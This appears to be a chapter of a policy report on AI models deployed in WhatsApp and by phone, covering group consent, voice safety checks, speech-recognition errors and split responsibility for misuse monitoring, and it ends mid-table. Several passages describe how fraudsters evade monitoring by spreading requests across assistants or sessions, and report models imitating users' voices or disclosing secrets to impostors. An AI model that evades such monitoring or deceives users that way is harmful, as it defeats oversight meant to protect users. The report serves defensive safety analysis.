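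Applying the youngest member's settings to everyone in the group is easy to explain and protects a child no matter who asks the question. But it is hard to know whether the group includes a child. WhatsApp doesn't give deployers users' ages, and if a system estimates them, each additional member adds another chance of error.

The hypothetical age classifier described earlier wrongly flagged 5% of adults in a company's own app and 15% on WhatsApp. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one person in a group of ten adults is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, in the company's app and 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, on WhatsApp. If one flag were enough to switch the whole group to the teenage version, most all-adult groups of this size on WhatsApp would get it. If the deployer instead waited until the classifier flagged two members, it would miss every group with a single child unless the classifier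 also wrongly flagged an adult.

The deployer could ask whoever adds the assistant whether the group includes anyone under 18. Parents in a family group would have little reason to lie, and their answer would be more accurate than a classifier's estimate. This works less well in a large gaming group whose members have never met.

Mendes (2026) reported in *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* that WhatsApp's new controls for teenagers' accounts also include group alerts for parents. Restricting what a teenager can ask Meta AI isn't enough in a group. If a teenager's uncle asks it for a crude joke or advice on extreme fasting, the teenager reads the reply too, so the restrictions have to depend on who is in the group as well as who is asking.

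### When one member decides for everyone

A member who uses an assistant in a group chat may send it other people's messages. Suppose one member of a twelve-person support group for an illness shares a long discussion with Meta AI and asks which treatment sounded best. Meta may then receive the symptoms of the other eleven members, who never agreed to share them with the company.

Other features make the same choice less visible. *WhatsApp is using Meta AI to read your group chats* (Kumar, 2025) describes Message Summaries, which gives one person a private overview of unread messages. *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (Sobotka, 2026) reports that in July 2026 WhatsApp was testing Side Chat, which lets someone privately ask Meta AI about a particular conversation. WhatsApp says it uses Private Processing for features that draw on personal messages. Private Processing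 addresses what Meta learns, but the other members still haven't agreed to let a machine analyse what they wrote.

Arguably, adding an assistant to a group chat doesn't require every member's consent. Any member can already show the chat to a friend, and most people accept that risk when they write. Asking everyone also quickly becomes impractical. In a group of 200, one person who never opens the app could block an assistant that everyone else wants.

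People forget most of what they hear in conversation, but an assistant's deployer may keep the text. An agent with access to one person's messages, email and calendar can also combine small clues about somebody else to infer something sensitive. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists such inferences among the harms to people who never used the assistant. Other harms it lists include assistants confusing one person's words with another's, and a case in which an impostor got an agent to broadcast false claims about someone.

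Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies and found 118 separate examples of risk when an assistant built for one user involved other people. Of these, 94 rested on evidence from the study itself and 24 on argument. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 and had suggested one for another 70. These counts depend on what researchers chose to study, so they don't measure how common or serious each harm is in daily life.

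The tools built so far to support consent are mostly for cameras and microphones. For example, they crop images or filter out bystanders' voices. For shared text, researchers have mainly proposed remedies rather than built them, such as clearer rules on who may reuse the text and visible signs of who is reusing it.

A messaging platform could adopt a workable rule without asking every member of a 200-person group for permission. It could keep the assistant off until an administrator turned it on, tell everyone when that happened, and let each member exclude their own messages. The assistant's answers would sometimes be worse because it would see only part of the conversation. WhatsApp currently lets members call Meta AI unless someone has turned on the setting that prevents it. That default may be tolerable in a group planning a birthday, but it's a poor one for a support group.

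### GroupGPT and rewriting messages on the device

An assistant that joins in without being called creates a harder version of the consent problem, because some program has to read every message to decide when to speak. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGPT*, propose doing this reading with small models near the user and sending a cleaned-up version of the conversation to a large model only when the assistant has something to add. It works like this:

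1. Software turns pictures, videos and voice messages into text.
2. A small model, the intervention judge, reads the last 20 messages and decides whether to stay silent or step in, perhaps to correct a fact or calm an argument.
3. At the same time, another small model rewrites each new message to make personal details more general.
4. If the judge decides to step in, GPT-4o receives up to 50 rewritten messages and writes the reply.

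To train the judge, the researchers collected real conversations from nearly 50 group chats with every member's consent. GPT-4o labelled the right moments to step in across 2,500 segments of these conversations, and people corrected the labels used for testing. The small judge was right about whether to speak 83% of the time, close to the human evaluators' 86% and well above GPT-4o's 58%. But the researchers had deliberately labelled the data to favour speaking up, so a model that tended to stay quiet would score badly even if many groups liked it better.

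Thirty people then tried GroupGPT in group discussions. GPT-4 rated GroupGPT's replies 4.72 out of 5 on average. The researchers estimated that in a group with 1,500 messages a day, the system would cut the text sent to the large model from about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a year to 0.66 billion. Only 9% of participants reported any discomfort with the assistant, but the participants had volunteered to talk with one.

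Participants rated the full system 4.57 out of 5, only slightly below the 4.64 they gave a version without the privacy rewriting. In the questionnaire, 84% felt that the rewriting had removed most private information, but their impressions don't show how many details got through. Pictures and video are also a weak point because the system described them with a 32-billion-parameter model, which is probably too large to run on a phone. A photo of a prescription might therefore reach a server before the rewriting began.

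GroupGPT mainly limits what the company running the large model learns. It could change "Nasrin is pregnant" to "a family member has health news" before GPT-4o sees it, which would help if the company's logs leaked. It does much less to keep one member's secrets from the rest of the group. If Nasrin had told only the assistant, a reply mentioning a family member's health news could be enough for her relatives to guess that she is pregnant.

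## Voice messages and phone calls

The woman asking about paracetamol could record her question or ask it in a call instead of typing it. For someone who is hurt or has never learned to read, speaking may be the only practical way to ask. An assistant can also learn things from speech that it can't from text, such as whether the speaker sounds like a child, but it has less time to check a reply and may mishear.

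### Voice notes, calls and phone lines

The deployer receives a voice note as a complete recording and can take several seconds to reply, as it can with text. In a live call inside an app, a silence that long feels like a fault. An ordinary phone call has the same time pressure, often with poorer sound and no screen, so the assistant has to speak every warning and helpline number.

OpenAI runs a phone line of this kind, *1-800-ChatGPT*, which in September 2026 offered callers with American or Canadian numbers 30 free minutes a month. Callers must be at least 13, but they don't need an account, so OpenAI may not have their birth dates. The company stores calls and transcripts for a limited time, may review them for safety, and can block a number.

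When OpenAI's phone line opened in December 2024, a reporter for Sherwood News called twice. On the second call, the assistant remembered nothing from the first, but it again said it was an AI and that OpenAI might review the conversation. A spoken notice on each call works better than a written one that scrolls out of sight in a chat.

In Europe, the same number is a WhatsApp contact. ChatGPT left WhatsApp in January 2026 and returned in July, according to Europa Press' *ChatGPT vuelve a estar disponible dentro de WhatsApp* (2026). PCWPlus' *Visszatért a ChatGPT a WhatsAppra Magyarországon is* reported that it accepts voice messages there.

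### Turning speech into text and back

One common design joins three programs:

1. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into a transcript.
2. A language model reads the transcript and writes an answer.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud.

The deployer can check the transcript before step 2 and the answer before step 3, with the same classifiers it uses for typed messages. But the transcript usually leaves out crying, slurred speech and the pitch of a child's voice, and some of its words may be wrong.

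### Models that take in and produce sound

A speech-to-speech model works on the sound itself:

1. The app streams the caller's voice to the model.
2. The model generates speech, usually along with a text version of its own words.
3. The app holds the sound briefly and plays it.

A deployer who wants a transcript of the caller's words needs a separate recogniser to produce it. OpenAI's developer documentation warns that this transcript may differ from how the voice model interpreted the audio. The transcript can also arrive after the reply has started, according to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*. A check on the transcript might therefore approve a question that the model interpreted differently, or flag one that the model is already answering.

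LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a stricter setup, in which software checks the transcript before the model may respond. Deployers can also check the text of a reply as it arrives and cut the reply off, or check its audio. Willison (2024), in *8th August 2024*, quotes OpenAI's account of rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added a classifier that checks the output audio and blocks any voice the company hasn't approved.

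Newer voice models make it harder to fit in a safety check. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the models that became ChatGPT's default voices in July. They listen continuously, even while speaking, so they don't need to wait for the caller to finish.

### Why a reply can start before its check ends

*SentGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for written replies, gives formulas for the delay that safety checks add. Suppose a model generates *N* tokens at *v* tokens per second, in *M* sentence-sized chunks, and each check takes *D* seconds. Generating the reply takes *N*/*v* seconds, and one check at the end adds *D*. Pausing to check every chunk adds *MD*. Checking each chunk while the model generates the next adds only *D*, as long as each check finishes before the next chunk does.

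SentGuard's average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 0.036 seconds. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the times before speech synthesis would be:

| Method | First words ready | Whole reply ready |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause to check each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Check each chunk while writing the next | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

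Reading 160 tokens aloud takes most of a minute, so a fast safety check could easily stay ahead of the voice. Harmful speech can still get through if the app plays audio as soon as it arrives while the check runs in parallel. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explains that a parallel check can block the next token only if it decides faster than the model generates. Some dangers also become clear only after several sentences, when the caller has already heard the first.

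Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop the voice. According to Pydantic's developer documentation, the provider generates audio well ahead of playback, so the software also has to discard whatever hasn't played yet. A deployer can delete a bad text message but can't take back spoken advice such as "Yes, take two more" once the caller has heard it, so for health questions, a short silence while the safety check finishes is worth it.

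### Refusals in speech and in text

Older voice models refused harmful requests less often when the requests were spoken rather than written. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested models on the same harmful requests in writing and in synthetic speech with different emotions. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of written requests and an average of 4.98% of spoken ones. For Typhoon-audio, the rates were 56.35% and 79.59%.

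More recent results are better for plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight model variants in English and Chinese and found that most refused about as often in speech as in text. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose from 82.5% in English text to 92.1% in clear speech. But it revealed credentials such as account numbers in 77.7% of clearly spoken tests, compared with 23.9% of written ones.

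Refusal rates also don't show whether a model recognised the danger. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) examined nine models' answers to spoken requests. For seven of them, all open-source, the most common failure was answering without recognising the harm. Training those models to refuse more firmly wouldn't help much if they don't recognise which requests are harmful.

### Advice to someone who is hurt

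Most people who need protection aren't making harmful requests. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026) gave four assistants an account by an upset person who had been injured in a fight over a personal item. They typed the account into each assistant 30 times and played recordings by ten speakers to its voice version 30 times.

| Assistant | Advised medical care, typed | Advised medical care, spoken | Median words, typed | Median words, spoken |
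|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 217 | 76 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 404 | 44 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 118 | 113 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 388 | 42 |

Shorter answers explain part of the drop, but GPT's spoken answers left out the advice nine times even though they were about as long as its written ones. Grok expressed sympathy every time, so a caller could feel comforted without having heard that a head injury needs attention.

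The researchers also sent the recordings through the companies' developer interfaces, which deployers use. Claude's interface doesn't accept sound, so Claude received a transcript and measurements of the voice. All four models advised medical care every time, but none ever asked whether the person was safe. A deployer would have to add that question to the model's instructions. The study tested only one scenario, so it can't show how often voice assistants omit such advice in general.

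*Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference in medical knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-realtime scored 3.4 percentage points lower on 500 medical exam questions in audio than in text, and 5.1 points lower when the questions began with an expression of fear.

They also ran 38 scripted conversations that ended with a request from a distressed user, such as asking the model to be their therapist or to check in every day. The model agreed in 58% of conversations when it replied aloud and 63% when it replied in writing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

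### How often recognisers mishear

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition systems on 690 hours of mostly spontaneous speech, largely from YouTube. The table gives word error rates for the best system in each row and two widely used ones. The last row counts only errors in specialist terms.

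| Speech | Best system | Whisper Large v3 | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Indian accent | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| English, Scottish accent | 24% | 27% | 44% |
| Vietnamese | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| Indonesian | 15% | 27% | 38% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 37% | 70% | 64% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 51% | 92% | 71% |
| Children, English | 18% | 21% | 36% |
| Older adults, English | 14% | 17% | 37% |
| Medical terms, English | 12% | 14% | 32% |

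A deployer could easily miss these problems by testing on recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The best system's error rate for Indonesian was only 3% on FLEURS, a standard set of such recordings.

Phone lines can make speech recognition less accurate. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers on recordings compressed the way older mobile networks do. The average error rate for English conversation rose only from 19.9% to 22.9%, but a similar measure for Korean rose from 19.5% to 47.6%. Very short English utterances had error rates of 39% to 74%, depending on the recogniser. This is a serious weakness when an assistant asks how many tablets someone has taken, because the answer may be a single word such as "eight".

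### One misheard word

*MedAstra* (2026) uses a pair of easily confused words, hypotension (low blood pressure) and hypertension (high blood pressure), to illustrate how a recognition error can mislead a medical assistant. Suppose Nasrin sends a voice note:

1. She says, "The doctor says I have hypotension. Should I change how much salt I eat?"
2. The recogniser writes "hypertension".
3. The model advises her to eat less salt, which is sensible for high blood pressure but could make low blood pressure worse.
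4. A classifier compares the transcript with the answer and finds nothing wrong, because they match.

The recogniser got one word in fourteen wrong, an error rate of 7%, which equals the best result in the table above. Spell-checking wouldn't help because both words are real. Losing a small word can do as much damage. *Beyond WER* (2026) gives an example in which a patient said they didn't see a circular rash, but noise removed the word "don't" and the medical note recorded a rash.

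Transcription errors may also be more common when a safety check matters most. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that two versions of Whisper made noticeably more mistakes on passages about self-harm, although the speech was synthetic.

The assistant can catch many of these errors by repeating the important fact in plain words: "You have low blood pressure, is that right?" After a voice note, it can also send the transcript for the user to correct.

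### Other people in the room

A microphone picks up people who aren't talking to the assistant. OpenAI advises callers to use its phone line somewhere quiet because background noise can trigger unintended responses. Chen and colleagues warn that an assistant can also mistake one speaker for another. If Nasrin is asking about paracetamol while her sister says "she's had eight already" about biscuits, the model may answer as though Nasrin had taken eight tablets.

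Interruptions can also cut off a warning. OpenAI's interface lets the app delete from the model's record of the conversation any part of a reply that the caller didn't hear. Without that step, the model could continue as if the caller had heard the advice to call a doctor.

Safety on a voice call depends on who can hear the answer as well as who is speaking. Wang and colleagues played sensitive requests to models with other people audibly talking nearby. GPT-4o-Audio answered 91.5% of them as though the caller were alone. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged the listeners 94.3% of the time, mostly by giving a warning and then answering. A warning spoken over a loudspeaker can itself reveal that the subject is private, so the model should keep it vague, perhaps by asking whether this is a good time to talk.

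Models did worse when the speaker was a child. In one test, a child's voice asked how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered all such requests as if an adult had asked, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 59.5% of the time.

The models had more trouble adjusting their answers for a child than recognizing a child's voice. When asked directly, Qwen3-Omni identified 90% of the children's voices, but it took the child's age into account in only 0.5% of its ordinary answers. Adding a written note that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of appropriate answers from 39.5% to 85%. A deployer could therefore run a separate voice classifier and pass its result to the model as text.

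Real children may be harder to protect than these results suggest, because the test used synthetic voices. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on synthetic child speech and 21.7% on real children saying the same words.

### Guessing age and identity from a voice

Voice could add a rough signal of age to the others a deployer has. The best model in VoxSafeBench judged speakers' ages correctly 76% of the time, compared with 95% for people. The benchmark's voices ranged from children to older adults, and telling a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old would be much harder.

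An assistant that recognises individual voices could tell Nasrin from Rafi on the phone they share, which it can't do from the phone number. Wang and colleagues tested this with recordings of either a secret's owner or an impostor asking for the secret. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 77.2% accuracy in English (guessing would score 50%), but it still told impostors the secret about 36% of the time. Software built specifically to recognise speakers can do much better, but a relative could still play it a recording of the owner's voice.

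Cloned voices are a stronger reason not to rely on voice matching. Wang and colleagues made most of their test speech with CosyVoice3, a program that imitates a voice from a sample. On a standard measure of similarity to the original speaker, its English speech scored 71.8%, compared with 73.4% for real recordings. Anyone with a few of Nasrin's voice notes could try to clone her voice. A voice match might be enough to choose a preferred language, but it shouldn't give access to health notes.

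The law also treats voice identification as sensitive. Under the EU's GDPR, a voice recording is personal data. Using its features to uniquely identify someone triggers stricter rules for biometric data, which generally require explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Illinois requires companies to give notice and get a written release before collecting a voiceprint, and people can sue companies that don't. Guessing a speaker's age group without identifying them may avoid the GDPR's stricter rules, but the recording is still personal data.

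### People who cannot read or type

Speech makes an assistant available to people who can't use text. In a seven-month pilot of Avaaj Otalo, a telephone service in the Indian state of Gujarat, 51 small-scale farmers used recorded speech and simple menus to ask questions and hear other people's answers. None had taken part in an online community before. The pilot shows that speech can bring in new users, but because people answered the questions, it doesn't show whether AI advice is safe for those users.

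OpenAI's developers showed their phone line working on flip phones and a rotary phone, so a caller needs neither a smartphone nor the ability to read. But the line doesn't accept calls from India, and Meta's terms bar competing general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business API there. A farmer in Gujarat who wanted to send a voice note to an assistant on WhatsApp would have to use Meta AI or a specialised service, such as one run by a farming charity.

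## Detecting misuse when several companies handle the conversation

A charity that runs a WhatsApp assistant for farmers in Gujarat will get messages that have nothing to do with crops. A farmer may say in a voice note that he is in debt and doesn't want to go on. A fraudster may use the assistant to write fake loan offers in good Gujarati. Meta, the charity and the model provider could each notice that something was wrong, but each would have only part of the information that an AI company has about users of its own app.

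### Monitoring in a provider's own app

Suppose the fraudster has an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account. On Monday he asks for a friendly greeting to farmers, on Tuesday for the life story of an invented loan officer, and on Wednesday for a polite way to request an "activation fee". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describe broadly similar ways of catching him:

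1. Software checks what users write. OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each look for a particular kind of harm.
2. A classifier flags Wednesday's message. Anthropic can react at once by adding instructions that steer Claude's reply, or in a few cases by stopping the reply altogether.
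3. A trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks at how the user has behaved over time. Next to the activation fee, the greeting and the life story look like parts of a fraud.
4. The company looks for other accounts that belong to the same person or show the same pattern.
5. It warns him or closes his account. OpenAI may also ban his other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal.
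6. In the most serious cases, the company goes to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Providers report child sexual abuse material whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for these reports, in the first half of 2026.

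The reviewer can examine only conversations that are still stored. When a Claude user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?* But if Anthropic's classifier has flagged the chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

The procedure can fail even when one company controls every step. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

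OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government that the company would refer the account to the police under its current rules. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. The software had flagged the first account in June, so the failures were in human judgement and in linking the accounts, both of which are harder when the conversation runs through a messaging app.

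### The same steps on WhatsApp

If the fraudster uses the charity's assistant instead, three companies hold the information that a reviewer at OpenAI would have had in one place.

| | Meta | Deployer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Yes | Often, unless a username hides it | Only if the deployer sends it |
| Message text | Decrypts and forwards it, and may use it only as the deployer instructs | Yes | Whatever the deployer sends |
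| Metadata | Patterns of messages across WhatsApp, and spam reports | Times of messages to this assistant | Times of the deployer's requests |
| History | Up to 30 days on the business API | As long as it chooses | Usually up to 30 days, and longer for some flagged text |
| Other accounts | Other WhatsApp accounts, and Facebook or Instagram accounts that the user has connected | None outside its own service | Other customers' traffic, without knowing which requests come from the same person |
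| Possible action | Ban the number or restrict the deployer | Stop answering, bring in staff or contact the authorities | Refuse a request, block one user's identifier or cut off the deployer |

The entries for Meta's handling of text come from Meta's *Data Privacy & Security*. Meta can read messages on the business API, but it holds them as the deployer's contractor and so has no general right to search them for fraud. WhatsApp watches for unusual patterns, such as a business that tries to message everyone, but a fraudster who asks one assistant for help with his wording doesn't produce such a pattern.

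Automatic detection carries over fairly well. The provider can run classifiers on each request, and the charity can add its own, perhaps with the free moderation tool that OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends. Some checks may still be missing, depending on the provider. Anthropic describes matching uploaded images against databases of known abuse material on its own products, while OpenAI scans images sent through its developer interface too.

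The problems begin when an employee of the provider reviews Wednesday's request. The employee may see the messages the charity attached to it, but needs another way to find the fraudster's earlier requests. The charity can read the whole thread, but may have nobody assigned to do so.

Linking accounts is harder still. Meta might recognise that the fraudster's number belongs to a larger group, but it doesn't receive the provider's flag. The charity can block him, but he may return with a new SIM. If the police get involved, the provider may have the text of the conversation but not his name, while the charity may have his phone number but little experience of deciding when to report. In the first half of 2026, governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data. For a conversation on WhatsApp, officers might have to approach the charity as well as the provider to identify the user.

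### Identifiers that deployers send to providers

Deployers can partly solve the reviewer's problem by labeling each request with a code that stays the same for each user. The provider can then group a user's requests without learning who the user is. OpenAI calls this code a safety identifier. Its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells deployers to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which means running it through a formula that always turns the same input into the same code and is very hard to reverse.

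Suppose the charity has 50,000 users who each send ten messages a month. A reviewer who finds the fraudster's third request can use identifiers to pull up the other two, instead of searching for them among the charity's 500,000 messages.

Hashing protects phone numbers poorly because there are so few of them. The researchers who listed WhatsApp's accounts had narrowed the world's plausible mobile numbers to 63 billion. A good graphics card can compute over a billion hashes per second with common hash functions, so someone could hash all of those numbers within about a minute and look for a match. A deployer should instead hash the business-scoped ID that WhatsApp supplies, preferably with a secret key. It should also keep the same safety identifier for a user when WhatsApp reports that the user's ID has changed.

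Identifiers also help a provider avoid punishing a whole organisation for one user's misuse. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, if a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model. With an identifier, OpenAI can instead block only that user, or hold back a suspicious reply while it runs more checks.

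OpenRouter, which passes requests from developers to many providers, similarly warns that requests without an identifier share one identity for the whole account, so one person's misuse can get everybody blocked. For a charity, that could mean 50,000 farmers losing advice during planting season.

OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and its blocks on individual users currently cover biological and chemical risks, so they wouldn't stop a loan scam. Identifiers also don't carry over between its interfaces. If the fraudster types on Monday and calls on Tuesday, the charity has to send the same code to the text model and the voice model separately. On a shared phone, a block would shut out the whole family, and OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier.

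The deployer also chooses the code, so a careless or dishonest deployer could give a blocked user a new one. OpenAI mainly guards against this by threatening to cut off the whole organisation.

A patient fraudster could avoid all of this by asking one WhatsApp assistant for the greeting, another for the life story and a third for the activation fee. Even if all three used the same provider, it would receive three unrelated identifiers, so it would hold the text of the entire scheme but couldn't tell that the requests came from one person.

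### When the provider keeps no logs

An identifier is much less useful if there is no stored conversation to look up. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its developer interface for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same usual limit. Some customers get permission to have the text left out of the logs, and OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules.

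A deployer can become responsible for detecting misuse because it cares about privacy. A customer needs approval for special monitoring controls to have OpenAI store its data in India or any other region outside the United States. For India, these controls exclude the text from the ordinary abuse logs. The charity might choose Indian storage to protect its farmers' privacy and then have to watch for misuse itself.

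OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that without stored text, the checks OpenAI had been using judge each interaction alone. The fraudster's greeting on Monday and his life story on Tuesday would therefore both pass. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a more dangerous example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, also warns that detection may be less accurate when no person reviews the results.

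Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage with Claude Fable 5, because serious misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts. Regulated businesses objected. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the model without data storage. OpenAI has been developing its own way to monitor conversations that its staff can't read.

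Anthropic worked out its design with large banks and other big companies, which already employ people to investigate suspicious activity, so sending the warnings to the customer makes sense for them. It makes less sense for a charity where the person who receives the warning also answers the phone and orders the seeds, and nobody has been trained to tell fraud from an odd request.

### A scam centre in Cambodia

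Large companies have combined their evidence of misuse at least a few times. In August 2025, WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI reported disrupting scams they had linked to a criminal centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. They quickly moved the target to Telegram and assigned a first task, liking videos on TikTok. They told the target how much money this had already earned, then asked for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account.

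Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that scammers move people between services so that each company sees only part of the fraud. OpenAI could see someone writing the bait, WhatsApp could see the accounts that received the replies, and the payment took place elsewhere. WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, but the share linked to the Cambodian case is unknown.

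OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a related case in which OpenAI could see evidence of a scam that the targets could not. People who joined certain WhatsApp investment groups found half a dozen members discussing their trades, some confident and some hesitant. The scammers had written every part and had ChatGPT translate the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI could see that one user was producing all the members' messages. Luck also helped the investigation, because one of the scammers' bulk text messages reached an OpenAI investigator.

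The cooperation continued in 2026, when a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to another network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet. Judging by its own messages, the network had contacted hundreds of targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company banned the accounts and shared further information with other companies and the authorities. Some of the people running the scams may themselves have been victims of trafficking, so investigators have good reason to look beyond the accounts.

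These cases show that sharing can work between companies with full-time investigators. They don't show how many people the sharing saved from losing money, and the scammers kept trying to come back. The cases also involved ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI could examine directly. If the scammers had used the farming charity's assistant, OpenAI would have had only hashed codes that WhatsApp couldn't interpret. Only the charity, the smallest of the three, could have matched a code to a WhatsApp account, so the two companies would have needed its help to combine their information.

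### When someone may be suicidal

A fraud investigation can take weeks, but the farmer who says he doesn't want to go on may need help tonight.

Adults who use ChatGPT can name someone for OpenAI to alert if there is a serious concern that they may harm themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when its software detects such a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but none of the chat. OpenAI gives no figures for how often it meets the one-hour target.

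On the charity's assistant, the provider's model may be the first to detect the danger, if the recogniser transcribed the voice note correctly. But the provider doesn't know where the farmer is, because the request comes from the charity's server and carries that server's network address. O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would direct people to local helplines when it had their location. Here, the charity has to put the country and the right helpline in the model's instructions.

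The charity can usually choose a national helpline from the country code WhatsApp gives it, though the code can point to the wrong country when someone is working abroad with a number from home. Meta knows the farmer's number but isn't reading the chat for signs of despair, so the charity is the only one of the three that can easily combine what the farmer said with a way to reach him.

It can also have a person take over in the same chat, which OpenAI's Trusted Contact procedure doesn't include. The farmer wouldn't need to open another app or explain everything again. The counsellor should say that a human is now writing, since the farmer has no other way to tell.

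Human review of flagged conversations is difficult to staff. A larger health service might handle 10,000 conversations a day, ten of which involve suicidal intent. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce nine correct flags and about 100 false ones. If each flag took five minutes to read, staff would spend around nine hours a day on them. Keeping even one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, not counting holiday cover.

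Suppose the service has staff only from nine to five on weekdays. If the farmer sends his last message at 6 p.m. on Friday, a person first sees it 63 hours later, on Monday morning. By then the 24-hour window has closed, so the counsellor can't write "I've just read your message, are you safe?" She has to send a template and hope he answers.

A service that can't staff weekends should arrange for a crisis line to take these cases, and the assistant should give the helpline number at once. The assistant should also say plainly when a person will read the chat, because a farmer who believes help is already on the way may not call anyone else.

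### Who should be responsible

The argument for making the deployer responsible for detecting misuse is strongest in a crisis, because the deployer chose to offer the assistant, has the whole conversation, and can reply to the user. Providers' terms already tend to give it this responsibility when a customer opts out of logs. But the deployer may be a charity with three employees, and leaving everything to it would give the hardest decisions to the least experienced organisation. The deployer also can't see what a banned user does next with another assistant.

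Model providers have the classifiers, the trained reviewers and a view across many deployers. A new kind of fraud that looks like an isolated case to one charity may be obvious to a provider that has seen it fifty times. But to monitor better, the provider has to keep more of what farmers and patients write, even though most of them have never heard of it.

Meta can act against a phone number across all of WhatsApp, and it can see networks of accounts that neither of the other companies can. But it should not read every assistant's conversations, because Meta AI competes with many of these assistants and a duty to monitor them would give Meta a reason to study its rivals' chats. Meta could instead receive reports about particular accounts without reading anything else.

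A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each company can do. The deployer should be responsible for how the assistant replies to users in crisis and for having someone to refer them to. Providers should require user identifiers from any assistant open to the public, and should offer human review to small deployers that can't supply their own. Meta should give deployers a direct way to report a dangerous account and tell them whether it acted. At present, a charity can do little more than block a fraudster, who can still message the farmers from the same WhatsApp account.

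## Assistants that run where the provider cannot read the conversation

Meta runs WhatsApp's accounts as well as its own assistant, so unlike the charity's model provider, it can easily match a dangerous message to a phone number. It has deliberately given up that ability for some features by using a system called Private Processing, which runs the AI model in sealed parts of Meta's servers called trusted execution environments. WhatsApp first used the system to summarise unread messages and suggest wording. In May 2026, Meta extended it to whole conversations with Meta AI, which rules out most of the monitoring an AI company does in its own app.

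### From the phone to the sealed server

If the woman with the paracetamol question asked it through Private Processing, it would take the route described in Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026).

| Step | What it keeps private | What monitoring it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Her phone gets an anonymous credential, which proves that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp | Her account | Connecting the request to her age, past behaviour or other chats |
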